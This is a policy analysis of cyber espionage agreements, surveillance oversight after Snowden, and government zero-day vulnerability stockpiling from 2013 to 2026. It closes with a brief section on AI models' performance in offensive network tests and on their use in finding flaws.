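In 2015 the United States also reached a narrower agreement with China. Chinese hackers had been stealing trade secrets from American companies for years, and the companies often noticed. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the hackers were only moderately stealthy against alert targets. The hackers could continue because many companies had weak defences or had not installed patches for known flaws.

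In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report that traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. President Obama prepared to raise the issue with President Xi Jinping that June, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying drew attention away from it and let China call the American complaints hypocritical.

In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. These were its first charges against a foreign government's personnel for commercial hacking. American courts were unlikely to try the officers, but in April 2015 Obama gave himself another option by issuing an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in cyber theft. By late summer newspapers were reporting that he might use it against China before Xi's first state visit to Washington. On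 16 September Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

Sanctions would have overshadowed the visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official, to negotiate. SBS's *US, China vow not to engage in economic cyberespionage* reported that the two sides settled most of the agreement while he was in Washington.

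### What Obama and Xi agreed

Obama and Xi announced the agreement on 25 September 2015. Under the wording in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), an intrusion breaks the promise only if

- a government carries it out or knowingly supports it;
- the hackers steal intellectual property, such as trade secrets or other confidential business information;
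- they intend to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

The agreement did not cover sabotage or spying on governments. The Chinese air force could arguably still steal the design of an American fighter from its manufacturer without breaking the agreement, because the purpose would be military. Segal and Laskai note in *A New Old Threat* that thefts of technology with both civilian and military uses might also fall outside the ban.

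The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. Neither had to reveal anything about its hackers or their tools. According to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. Obama said the question was now whether actions would follow words, and that he would keep the option of sanctions.

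Obama also said that the United States did not steal secrets for commercial gain. If so, the agreement did not require it to change its behavior, just as it had already renounced biological weapons when it signed the ban on them. China agreed to give up a kind of theft its hackers had committed for years, and it had previously rejected the American distinction between commercial and other spying. China soon made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia.

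### What FireEye counted

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) has the most detailed public data on what happened next. The company reviewed 72 hacking groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found that they had broken into 262 networks between February 2013 and May 2016, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. FireEye counted only successful break-ins and learned about them mainly by investigating incidents and monitoring its customers' networks.

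The number of break-ins active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A FireEye analyst told FCW that the firm had tracked 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013. FireEye saw only 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

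FireEye described ten cases from the months after the agreement, one of which involved four companies. The hackers stole passwords and installed back doors, hidden ways to return later. In two cases they had gathered files, apparently to take them out, but FireEye did not report seeing any trade secrets taken. The reported activity is consistent with the agreement, which prohibits theft but not break-ins as such, and also with preparation for later theft.

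A blogger at emptywheel complained that FireEye had not shown where the decline occurred, and that the count might rise once companies discovered older intrusions. The second problem could be serious, because Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days before discovery for attacks that use a zero-day flaw. With a similar delay, FireEye would still have been missing many of the break-ins that began after July 2015, which covers the whole period since the agreement. The real delay was probably shorter, because many Chinese intrusions relied on known flaws. Late discovery also cannot easily explain why the numbers were already falling in 2014. FireEye, which sells protection against hackers, also had little reason to exaggerate the decline.

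### Why the break-ins declined

According to FireEye, the decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. American pressure may have, since the indictments came in May 2014, just before the numbers began to fall, and there was a further drop ahead of Xi's visit. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, listed the threat of sanctions among several causes in an interview that NDTV carried.

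Changes inside China are the main rival explanation for the decline. Xi was bringing the army's many hacking units under tighter control, and his anti-corruption campaign targeted officials who used state resources for private purposes. Soldiers who stole secrets for a local company in their spare time would have had reason to stop. The army's formal reorganization came too late to have started the decline, since Xi created a force for cyber operations only on 31 December 2015. But he had taken personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014, so the timing fits both explanations.

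Another possibility is that the hackers had only become harder to detect. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have already planned to move this work from the army's easily detected units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and used the agreement to gain credit for the change. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, China would have raised S instead of giving up the resource.

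American prosecutors later found some support for this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes a campaign that allegedly began by 2014 and continued into 2018. A group known as APT10 broke into firms that manage other companies' computers, then used stolen passwords to enter their clients' networks. A client might see only what looked like its own contractor logging in. If the allegations are true, the campaign continued throughout the period when FireEye's numbers were falling.

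Greater stealth probably explains only part of the decline. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the NSA accused China of breaking the agreement, but he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. The NSA could see more than private firms could, and Joyce could more easily have left the decline out. Most likely, American pressure and Xi's reforms together reduced the cruder thefts, while some of the more skilled hackers carried on. The agreement itself may have prolonged the lull, but the data cannot show by how much.

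### How the victims checked

The American side could check compliance with the agreement without access to China, because the evidence was on the victims' own networks. A company that finds an intruder can study the malicious code to see which computers it contacts, what files it copies and when its operators work. FireEye used clues like these, and language settings in the code, to judge which intrusions came from China. A careful attacker can fake some of these clues, so FireEye looked for several that were consistent with each other.

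Victims' records raise the chance of detecting cheating (τ in Coe and Vaynman's model) without improving the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict (M), because the monitored state does not have to open anything to inspection. They also reduce a problem the United States had faced with coded missile tests, which it could not complain about without revealing what its listening posts picked up. Private security firms could publish what they found on their clients' networks, so American intelligence agencies did not have to expose their own sources.

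The agreement depends on the thieves' intent, which victims could not see. FireEye gives the example of navigation technology, which could serve military, security and commercial ends equally well. To tell which purpose a theft served, an investigator would have to know who received the files in China. Relying on victims to detect violations also fails when they never notice the theft, so an agreement of this kind gives hackers a reason to become stealthier.

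### The evidence of a breach by 2018

In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, which develops satellite positioning technology. Prosecutors alleged that the three had acted for commercial advantage and private gain, but did not accuse the Chinese government of directing them. The indictment by itself therefore did not establish a breach of the US–China agreement.

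In 2018 people disagreed about whether China was keeping to the 2015 agreement. A Trump administration report, which was used to justify tariffs, accused China of continuing to steal from American companies. But James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Inside Cybersecurity that "most people think [the 2015 deal] is holding". An industry source told the same publication that the visible thefts had decreased but not stopped. By November Joyce thought China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year, according to C4ISRNET (2018). China's foreign ministry pointed to a government paper that said the country "firmly protects" intellectual property.

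The strongest public evidence came in December, when the Justice Department charged two alleged members of APT10. According to the indictment, they had worked with the Tianjin branch of the Ministry of State Security, which would make the Chinese government responsible. The victims were in at least 12 countries and included a bank, a mining company and a car parts supplier. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. He inferred a commercial motive partly because many of the victims worked in industries that China's official plans had singled out for growth. No court has tested the charges, and the administration brought them during a trade war with China. Still, the range of victims is hard to explain as ordinary military spying.

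Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the thefts resumed. China may never have meant to stop, or it may have made the agreement to protect its relations with Washington and decided it was no longer worth keeping once the United States imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The APT10 charges support the first explanation in the case of the Ministry of State Security. The second better fits the hackers who did pause, for at most about three years.

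## Limits on signals intelligence after the Snowden leaks, 2013 to 2026

In June 2013, as Obama prepared to confront Xi over commercial hacking, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had copied from the NSA. The documents described interception on a scale few outsiders had suspected, and many of the targets were allies. In October, Germans learned that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Der Spiegel reported that the agency also ran a listening post in the American embassy in Berlin. The following spring, the magazine reported 300 references to Merkel in an NSA database of foreign leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Germany fail to reach surveillance agreement* (2014).

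### The failed no-spy talks

The German government had wanted an agreement since the summer. On 12 August 2013, six weeks before a federal election, Merkel's chief of staff announced that the United States had offered a pact against mutual spying. Merkel had known since 7 August that Washington had agreed only to consider the idea, according to DW's *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go* (2015).

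*The Americans Lied to Us* (Leyendecker and Mascolo 2014) reported that by January 2014 the Americans would not promise to stop spying on German officials and politicians. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Obama pledged only not to monitor Merkel's phone. His officials offered closer intelligence sharing instead. In a press report that the website Artepolitica reposted, they said the Germans ended the talks in January because Merkel needed a no-spy clause for political reasons. In May, Obama said that the United States had no "blanket no-spy agreement with any country". Even the British–American understanding that grew out of the 1946 agreement allowed exceptions.

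Germany could hardly have checked such a promise. It asked to see the suspected listening post on the embassy's top floor, and the United States refused, according to AlterNet's *U.S. May Continue to Spy on German Political Leaders* (2014). German police cannot search an embassy without permission, and an antenna that only receives is hard to detect from the street. A tour would have proved little, since the NSA could have intercepted the same calls elsewhere. To prove that it had stopped, the agency would have had to reveal its full list of targets and the networks it could read, and any government that learned this could have switched to safer channels.

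The promise would also have had drawbacks for the United States. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, warned that every major European ally, Japan and South Korea would soon demand the same. A former CIA officer who had served in Germany told the Los Angeles Times that the United States needed to understand Germany's relationship with Russia. The following year, the United States renounced commercial theft much more easily because it said it did not engage in it.

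American spying on Germany continued. In July 2014, Germany expelled the CIA's station chief after German prosecutors began investigating two Germans suspected of passing secrets to American intelligence. Some American commentators said Germany's ties to Russia and Iran justified the spying (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). That August, German media reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had recorded calls by Hillary Clinton and John Kerry.

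### Rules that a state's own overseers check

Governments did accept another kind of restraint: they wrote rules for their own agencies and gave a few vetted judges, legislators and officials enough access to secret files to check compliance. These overseers work for the same state as the agencies, so their checks reveal nothing a rival could exploit. Unlike the closing of the Cipher Bureau in 1929, the rules also let the codebreakers keep working.

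In January 2014 Obama issued a directive, PPD-28, that gave foreigners some of the privacy protections Americans had. Agencies could use data collected in bulk, meaning without particular targets, for only six purposes, including detecting espionage, terrorism and cyber attacks. They could keep foreigners' personal information no longer than comparable information about Americans. In a speech the same day, Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose, but he did not name the leaders.

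Congress had created the most powerful overseer, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, in 1978. Its judges meet in secret and supervise a programme known as Section 702, under which agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence, describes the procedure in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Each year the government submits to the court the categories of intelligence it wants and its rules for choosing targets and for keeping and searching the data. The judges do not approve individual targets, but the Justice Department reviews each of the NSA's targeting decisions. The government must report to the court every violation it identifies, including the improper targeting of a foreigner.

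In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programmes, reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Congress ended the programme the next year. Overseers with access to secrets are not always sceptical of the programmes they review. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the collection repeatedly since 2006, and the board reviewed it only after Snowden had exposed it.

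In October 2022 President Biden replaced most of PPD-28 with an executive order. The order requires surveillance to be necessary for an intelligence priority and proportionate to it. It lists twelve legitimate objectives, and the president can add others in secret. The order also created the Data Protection Review Court for foreigners' complaints.

A European who suspects American surveillance complains through their national data protection authority. An American intelligence official investigates, and the complainant can then ask the review court to look at the secret files. Whatever the judges find, the complainant learns only that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy, and not whether there was any surveillance.

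| Overseer | Powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Can change, restrict or end collection under Section 702 | Relies on the government to report violations; has no say over most interception outside the United States |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reads secret files and publishes findings | Its advice is not binding |
| Data Protection Review Court | Can order agencies to delete data or change their practices | Hears complaints only from countries the US government has approved |

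### European courts and the leverage of data transfers

The European Court of Human Rights also set limits when it ruled on British and Swedish bulk interception on 25 May 2021. It held that countries may intercept in bulk if an independent body approves the operation beforehand, someone supervises it throughout, and independent review is possible afterwards.

The British system fell short because a minister approved the warrants, the applications did not say what kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts needed no prior approval for terms tied to a particular person. Britain had already replaced the law in question in 2016, so the ruling mostly confirmed an earlier change. Sweden's law failed partly because it did not require the authorities to consider people's privacy before sharing intercepts with foreign partners.

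The EU's Court of Justice could put pressure on the United States because American companies wanted European customers' data. EU law generally forbids companies to send personal data to a country without "essentially equivalent" protection. The European Commission can declare a country's protection adequate, which lets the data flow freely. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems challenged two such decisions on the United States, and the court struck down Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in July 2020 (Wery 2020, *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !*). According to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by Schrems's organization noyb, the reasons were American surveillance law and the lack of a legal remedy for Europeans.

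The judges compared American law, and what was publicly known about the surveillance programmes, with European standards, so they did not need to see classified files. Companies that depended on the transfers then had a reason to press Washington for changes. The United States offered an ombudsperson in 2016, after the first ruling, and the executive order and review court in 2022, after the second. The threat to transfers also harmed Europe, whose own companies use American cloud services. The EU court has less power over European governments' spying, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

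The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, has survived so far. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior approval. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, as Wery (2025) reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. The General Court held that judicial review after collection was sufficient. It assessed the framework as it stood in 2023, so it did not consider later changes in Washington.

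Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled as of November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). By then more than 3,700 organizations were using the framework.

### What the overseers found

Published figures show how many people the agencies target, but not who they are. Section 702 had 129,080 targets in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. ODNI reports 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, which is 2.7 times the 2017 number. The rules evidently did not shrink the programme, though it might have grown faster without them.

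The FBI committed the worst documented violations. It can search the collected messages for Americans who have been in contact with foreign targets. It made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that agents had searched for protesters, journalists, campaign contributors and members of Congress without any basis.

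The secret court had already rejected the FBI's search procedures in 2018, and a higher court upheld that decision, according to Lawfare. The FBI later changed its computer systems, training and disciplinary rules, and in 2024 Congress wrote some of the changes into law. In 2025 the bureau used 7,413 search terms connected with Americans. The earlier figure counted searches rather than search terms, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

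The true number of searches may be higher than the FBI's published totals, because the FBI may not have counted those made with one of its tools. The tool let users pick out people in contact with foreign targets, supposedly just by sorting messages. The Justice Department found that using it amounted to searching the raw data, and the FBI switched it off, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). In March 2026 the court renewed the programme for another year but objected to similar tools. The public learned of this only because The New York Times found out, according to The American Prospect (2026).

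The violations are well documented because the agencies must record their searches and show the records to overseers. No foreign government could have gathered such evidence from outside. But the FBI's improper searches went on for years under supervision, and most of those that became public concerned Americans.

### Overseers whom a president can dismiss

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the oversight board's Democratic members. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that this left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three members to conduct business. The board could no longer open or close projects, but The Record reported that its staff could continue work the board had already approved. In 2026 the staff published a report on Section 702, which is on the board's website.

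Two of the dismissed members sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but that summer the D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended the ruling. It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Supreme Court sided with Trump on 29 June 2026. The members' case was apparently still open that November, when James (2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

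The Supreme Court's decision also matters in Europe, because the trade commission enforces companies' promises under the Data Privacy Framework. noyb counted 259 references to the trade commission in the EU's decision approving the framework. It also pointed out that the review court is part of the Justice Department and that its independence depends on an executive order the president can change at any time. A European Commission official told a conference in November 2026 that the ruling chiefly affected the commercial side of the framework. That may be true of the trade commission's role, but noyb's objection about the review court remains. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting another challenge.

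### Privacy rules and spying between states

Sceptics say that all these rules protect people's privacy but leave spying between governments untouched, and the evidence largely supports this view. Foreign governments are one of the four subjects on which the secret court has approved collection under Section 702, and understanding them is also a legitimate objective under the 2022 order. In 2023, leaked Pentagon documents described private discussions among senior South Korean officials about supplying artillery shells, and attributed the information to signals intelligence. Such spying did not break Obama's promise, which covered only heads of state and government.

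The American debate over renewing Section 702 has also focused mainly on Americans. Critics want agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. A federal court had already held that the Constitution generally requires one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, when the law lapsed in June 2026. The lapse followed a failed House vote, described in DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026). Democratic support for renewal also collapsed after Trump chose a loyalist as acting intelligence chief.

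Collection has continued anyway, because the secret court's existing orders remain valid until 17 March 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In November 2026 a Republican senator proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*), so it is unlikely to give up much of that collection to reassure an ally.

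Defenders of the rules can reply that privacy limits restrict states, because agencies spy mostly on citizens of other countries. Europeans gained a complaints procedure that the United States would probably not have created without the EU court's rulings. Limits on how agencies use bulk data also apply to foreigners' messages. But there is little public evidence that these rules changed whom the agencies target abroad, whereas the FBI's searches for information about Americans fell sharply.

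The method also depends on trust in the overseers. European governments can read the American court's declassified opinions, follow lawsuits against the government and expect journalists to expose some abuses. China would have little reason to trust a secret American court, and the United States would have even less reason to trust a Chinese one.

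## Software vulnerabilities and cyber norms under strain, 2017 to 2026

The American government also relies on internal review to decide what its agencies do with zero-day vulnerabilities. An agency that finds one can keep it secret and use it to break into computers abroad, or it can tell the software's maker, who can repair it. Because the same software usually runs in the United States too, keeping the flaw secret leaves hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who finds it, but disclosing it means losing access to every target that installs the repair.

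### The cost of keeping a flaw

The choice depends heavily on how soon somebody else is likely to find the flaw. Some of the best data come from a private group that writes exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. The group let RAND, an American research institute, study 207 exploits it had collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before outsiders disclose the flaw it uses. Half last at least 5.07 years, but a quarter last no more than about eighteen months. Many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended, so the average rests partly on extrapolation. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software reliably predicted how long an exploit would last.

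Ablon and Bogart also calculated that outsiders find and disclose a median of 5.76 per cent of a stockpile in a year. But their survival figures show half the flaws lasting 5.07 years, which implies that about 12.8 per cent come to light each year if the risk is constant. The two calculations cover different sets of exploits, and the lower one includes flaws that a company unknowingly removed when it rewrote its program.

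In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 publicly reported flaws and found that 12.7 per cent had been discovered independently by more than one person. The share was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for Android phones. These are not yearly rates, and they come from popular products that many people search for flaws.

A government would most like to know how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps quiet about it. No public data show this. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between two secret stockpiles could be higher or lower than the overlap they measured. With their figures as a rough stand-in, the expected yearly cost of keeping a flaw is about

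C = (h + t)(1 − a)D

where

- h is the probability that a hostile party finds the flaw independently that year;
- t is the probability that somebody steals it from the agency;
- a is the probability that the attacker would have had another way in that was just as good;
- D is the damage an attack would do at home and to allies.

Suppose D is $1 billion, a is 0.5 and t is 0.01, all invented numbers. Keeping the flaw then costs about $34 million a year if h is 5.76 per cent, or $69 million if h is 12.8 per cent. The agency should keep the flaw only if the intelligence it yields is worth more than the cost.

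The formula also helps assess an argument for stockpiling that Ablon and Bogart set out. The argument is that keeping a flaw secret does little harm if software has so many flaws that attackers will use another once it is repaired (a is close to 1), or if flaws are so hard to find that a rival is unlikely to find the same one (h is close to 0). But where flaws are plentiful, the agency also loses little by reporting one, because it can replace it. And even a small chance of discovery matters if D is enormous. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if flaws last long enough and rivals seldom find them, even reviewers acting in good faith would rarely vote to share them.

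### WannaCry and NotPetya

For more than five years the NSA used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. SC Magazine, citing The Washington Post, reported that some NSA staff considered the tool so powerful that they wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw. Security experts quoted by Fortune (2017) said the agency told Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A month later an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other NSA tools.

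On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a worm that spread using the EternalBlue exploit, began encrypting files and demanding ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A patch had been available for two months, but many organizations had not installed it.

NotPetya followed in June. It started with a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread using leaked NSA tools and stolen passwords, which let it reach even patched machines. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage in the billions of dollars. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (Axios, 2018)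 cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure probably reflects infected computers more than money, since foreign companies reported several of the largest losses.

*Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* (Schneier, 2017) reports that the stolen collection contained five serious Windows zero-days, and that Microsoft fixed four of them only after the NSA warned it. Apparently nobody else had reported these four before then. A low rediscovery rate therefore gave little protection, because the danger came from theft (in the formula, t mattered more than h), and a single theft exposed many flaws at once.

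A rival can also copy a tool without a public leak, so an agency that uses a secret flaw risks revealing it to the victim. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that a group linked to China was using a version of one NSA tool by March 2016, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec suggested that the group may have reconstructed the tool from the network traffic of an American attack. Check Point Research found that another Chinese group had obtained the files of a different American exploit, built its own version in 2014 and used it against American targets.

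These cases suggest that the NSA waited too long to tell Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. If Microsoft had released the patch several years earlier, far fewer computers would have lacked it in 2017. The cases do not prove that the NSA was wrong to keep EternalBlue at all, because nobody outside the government knows what the agency learned with it.

### The American review process

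Since 2010, the United States has had a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The government kept the process itself secret until 2014, when it had to deny a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects websites. A lawsuit forced the government to release the first charter in 2016. On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a revised charter. It requires officials to reconsider after a year any decision to keep a flaw secret (The Washington Times, 2017).

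A US agency that finds a software flaw sends a description and a recommendation on whether to disclose it to a board. The board includes departments that want to break into computers and others that want to protect them, and it votes if they cannot agree. The charter says that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". But agencies need not submit flaws they bought under a confidentiality agreement or received from a foreign partner under similar terms. Agencies also largely ignored the procedure for its first three years, according to a former White House official quoted in Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

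The public record consists mostly of one page. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 29 new ones and ten that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The page does not give the number still secret, and no one in the intelligence agencies records how many of the disclosed flaws the software makers fixed. By law there should be a page for every year since 2018, but only this one was public when Zetter wrote in early 2025.

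Officials have long claimed to disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. Schneier, in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, cites an NSA director's figure of 91 per cent. If the 29 new flaws disclosed in 2023 were 90 per cent of that year's new cases, the board kept only about three, yet it also released ten that it had kept earlier. A stockpile that gains three flaws a year cannot lose ten a year for long, so either 2023 was unusual or the board had kept more in earlier years than the claim implies. The percentage also counts all flaws equally, so an agency could report dozens of minor ones while keeping one as serious as EternalBlue.

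Like the secret surveillance court, the board gives a rival no reason for confidence. Since September 2021, China has required companies selling network products there to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. The rule may speed up repairs, but it also means the Chinese state learns about flaws before most of the world's users can protect themselves.

### Sabotage, access and spying

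The eleven UN norms of 2015 say that states should not damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. They do not forbid governments to spy on each other. Many operations that Western officials describe as outrageous are therefore not clear breaches:

| Operation | Attributed to | Known effect | Under the UN norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | Wiped computers at Ukrainian banks, ministries and power companies, and at firms worldwide | Probable breach: it damaged civilian services indiscriminately |
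| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Russia | Disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as the invasion began | Arguable: Ukrainian forces used the network, but so did civilians in several countries |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Russia | Cut off Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million customers | Probable breach: most of those affected were civilians |
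| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | China | Gained access to American energy, water, transport and communications companies; no known sabotage | No clear breach while the hackers only hold access |
| Salt Typhoon, disclosed in 2024 | China | Copied call records from American telephone companies and listened to some calls | Spying, which the norms do not ban |

China denies involvement in both operations. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies said that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They judged that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, because many of the victims, such as water utilities, had little worth spying on. The United States may have done something similar. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the country had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid.

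In Axelrod and Iliev's model, China would do best to leave such access unused for years if nothing short of a war over Taiwan would make the stakes high enough. The absence of sabotage so far is therefore weak evidence that the norms restrained anyone. A norm against placing hidden access in another country's water supply would cover the most dangerous conduct of this kind, but investigators would often struggle to tell preparation for sabotage from spying, since both start with the same break-in.

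Salt Typhoon reached the systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, and targeted people in both parties' 2024 presidential campaigns. The intrusions alarmed officials in Washington, but a norm against them would also have bound American agencies, which had done much the same to foreign networks, as Snowden's documents showed.

Russia's conduct in Ukraine is the clearest evidence against the norms. Western governments had publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, but this did not prevent the attacks of 2022 and 2023. The norm against letting attackers use a country's territory has also weakened. After the invasion, Ukraine's government asked volunteers around the world to attack Russian websites, including those of banks, and Western governments did little to stop volunteers in their own countries.

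The norms give governments an agreed standard to cite when they accuse each other, but the public record since 2017 contains little evidence that the norms changed how states behaved.

### The UN talks and the Pall Mall Process

UN experts failed to agree on a report in June 2017, the same month as the NotPetya cyberattack, after disputes over how international law applies to cyber operations, including the right of self-defence. The talks later recovered, and in 2021 governments reaffirmed the eleven norms. A working group open to all UN members began meeting that year. Its practical results include a directory, opened in 2024, of officials whom other governments can contact during an incident.

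The group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The report added no new norms, but it created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to replace the series of temporary groups. Diplomats therefore no longer have to renegotiate every few years whether to keep talking. The forum has regular plenary sessions, two thematic groups and a review conference every five years, and its first organizational meeting was due by March 2026. It decides by consensus and cannot investigate an attack or say who was responsible. Russia wants a binding treaty, while most Western governments want states to keep the promises they have already made.

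Britain and France took a narrower approach in February 2024, when they started the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools. These include spyware that companies sell to governments and exploits that brokers sell to the highest bidder. In April 2025 more than twenty countries backed a voluntary code of practice, under which governments should regulate the companies, control exports and use the tools only lawfully and under supervision. Israel, where the spyware maker NSO Group is based, did not sign the founding declaration.

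Spyware sellers are easier to check than intelligence agencies. They need customers, staff and export licences, and researchers have found their spyware on victims' phones. Governments can also regulate a company without revealing what their own hackers can do. But the code does not restrict those hackers, and its focus on sellers will matter less if buyers can use AI to find flaws themselves.

### AI and the search for flaws

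AI models have become very good at attacking computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network at the UK government's AI Security Institute. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

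Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. Schneier (2026) notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, then repaired them. Any government that had been keeping one of those flaws secret for its own use has lost it. A company that can search its whole program before each release should leave fewer flaws for anyone to hoard.

Aspen Digital reports that software flaws are being found faster than they are repaired, and that in June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies urged companies to act within months. In July more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a meeting on AI and flaw discovery held by the CVE Program (2026), which catalogues known flaws. Their concerns included the growing volume of reports. In August over 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window"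 to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Faster discovery of flaws will hardly help some products. Of the exploits Ablon and Bogart studied, 13 worked against software whose makers had stopped issuing patches, so finding the flaw again would not close it. A separate RAND report found that makers issue minor updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones but only every 178 days for industrial control systems. Faster discovery therefore probably shortens the life of hoarded flaws a good deal in browsers and phones, but much less in factories, waterworks and power stations. This is an inference, since RAND's survival data end in 2016, before any of these models existed. The American government could provide better evidence by publishing how many of its secret flaws stop working each year.

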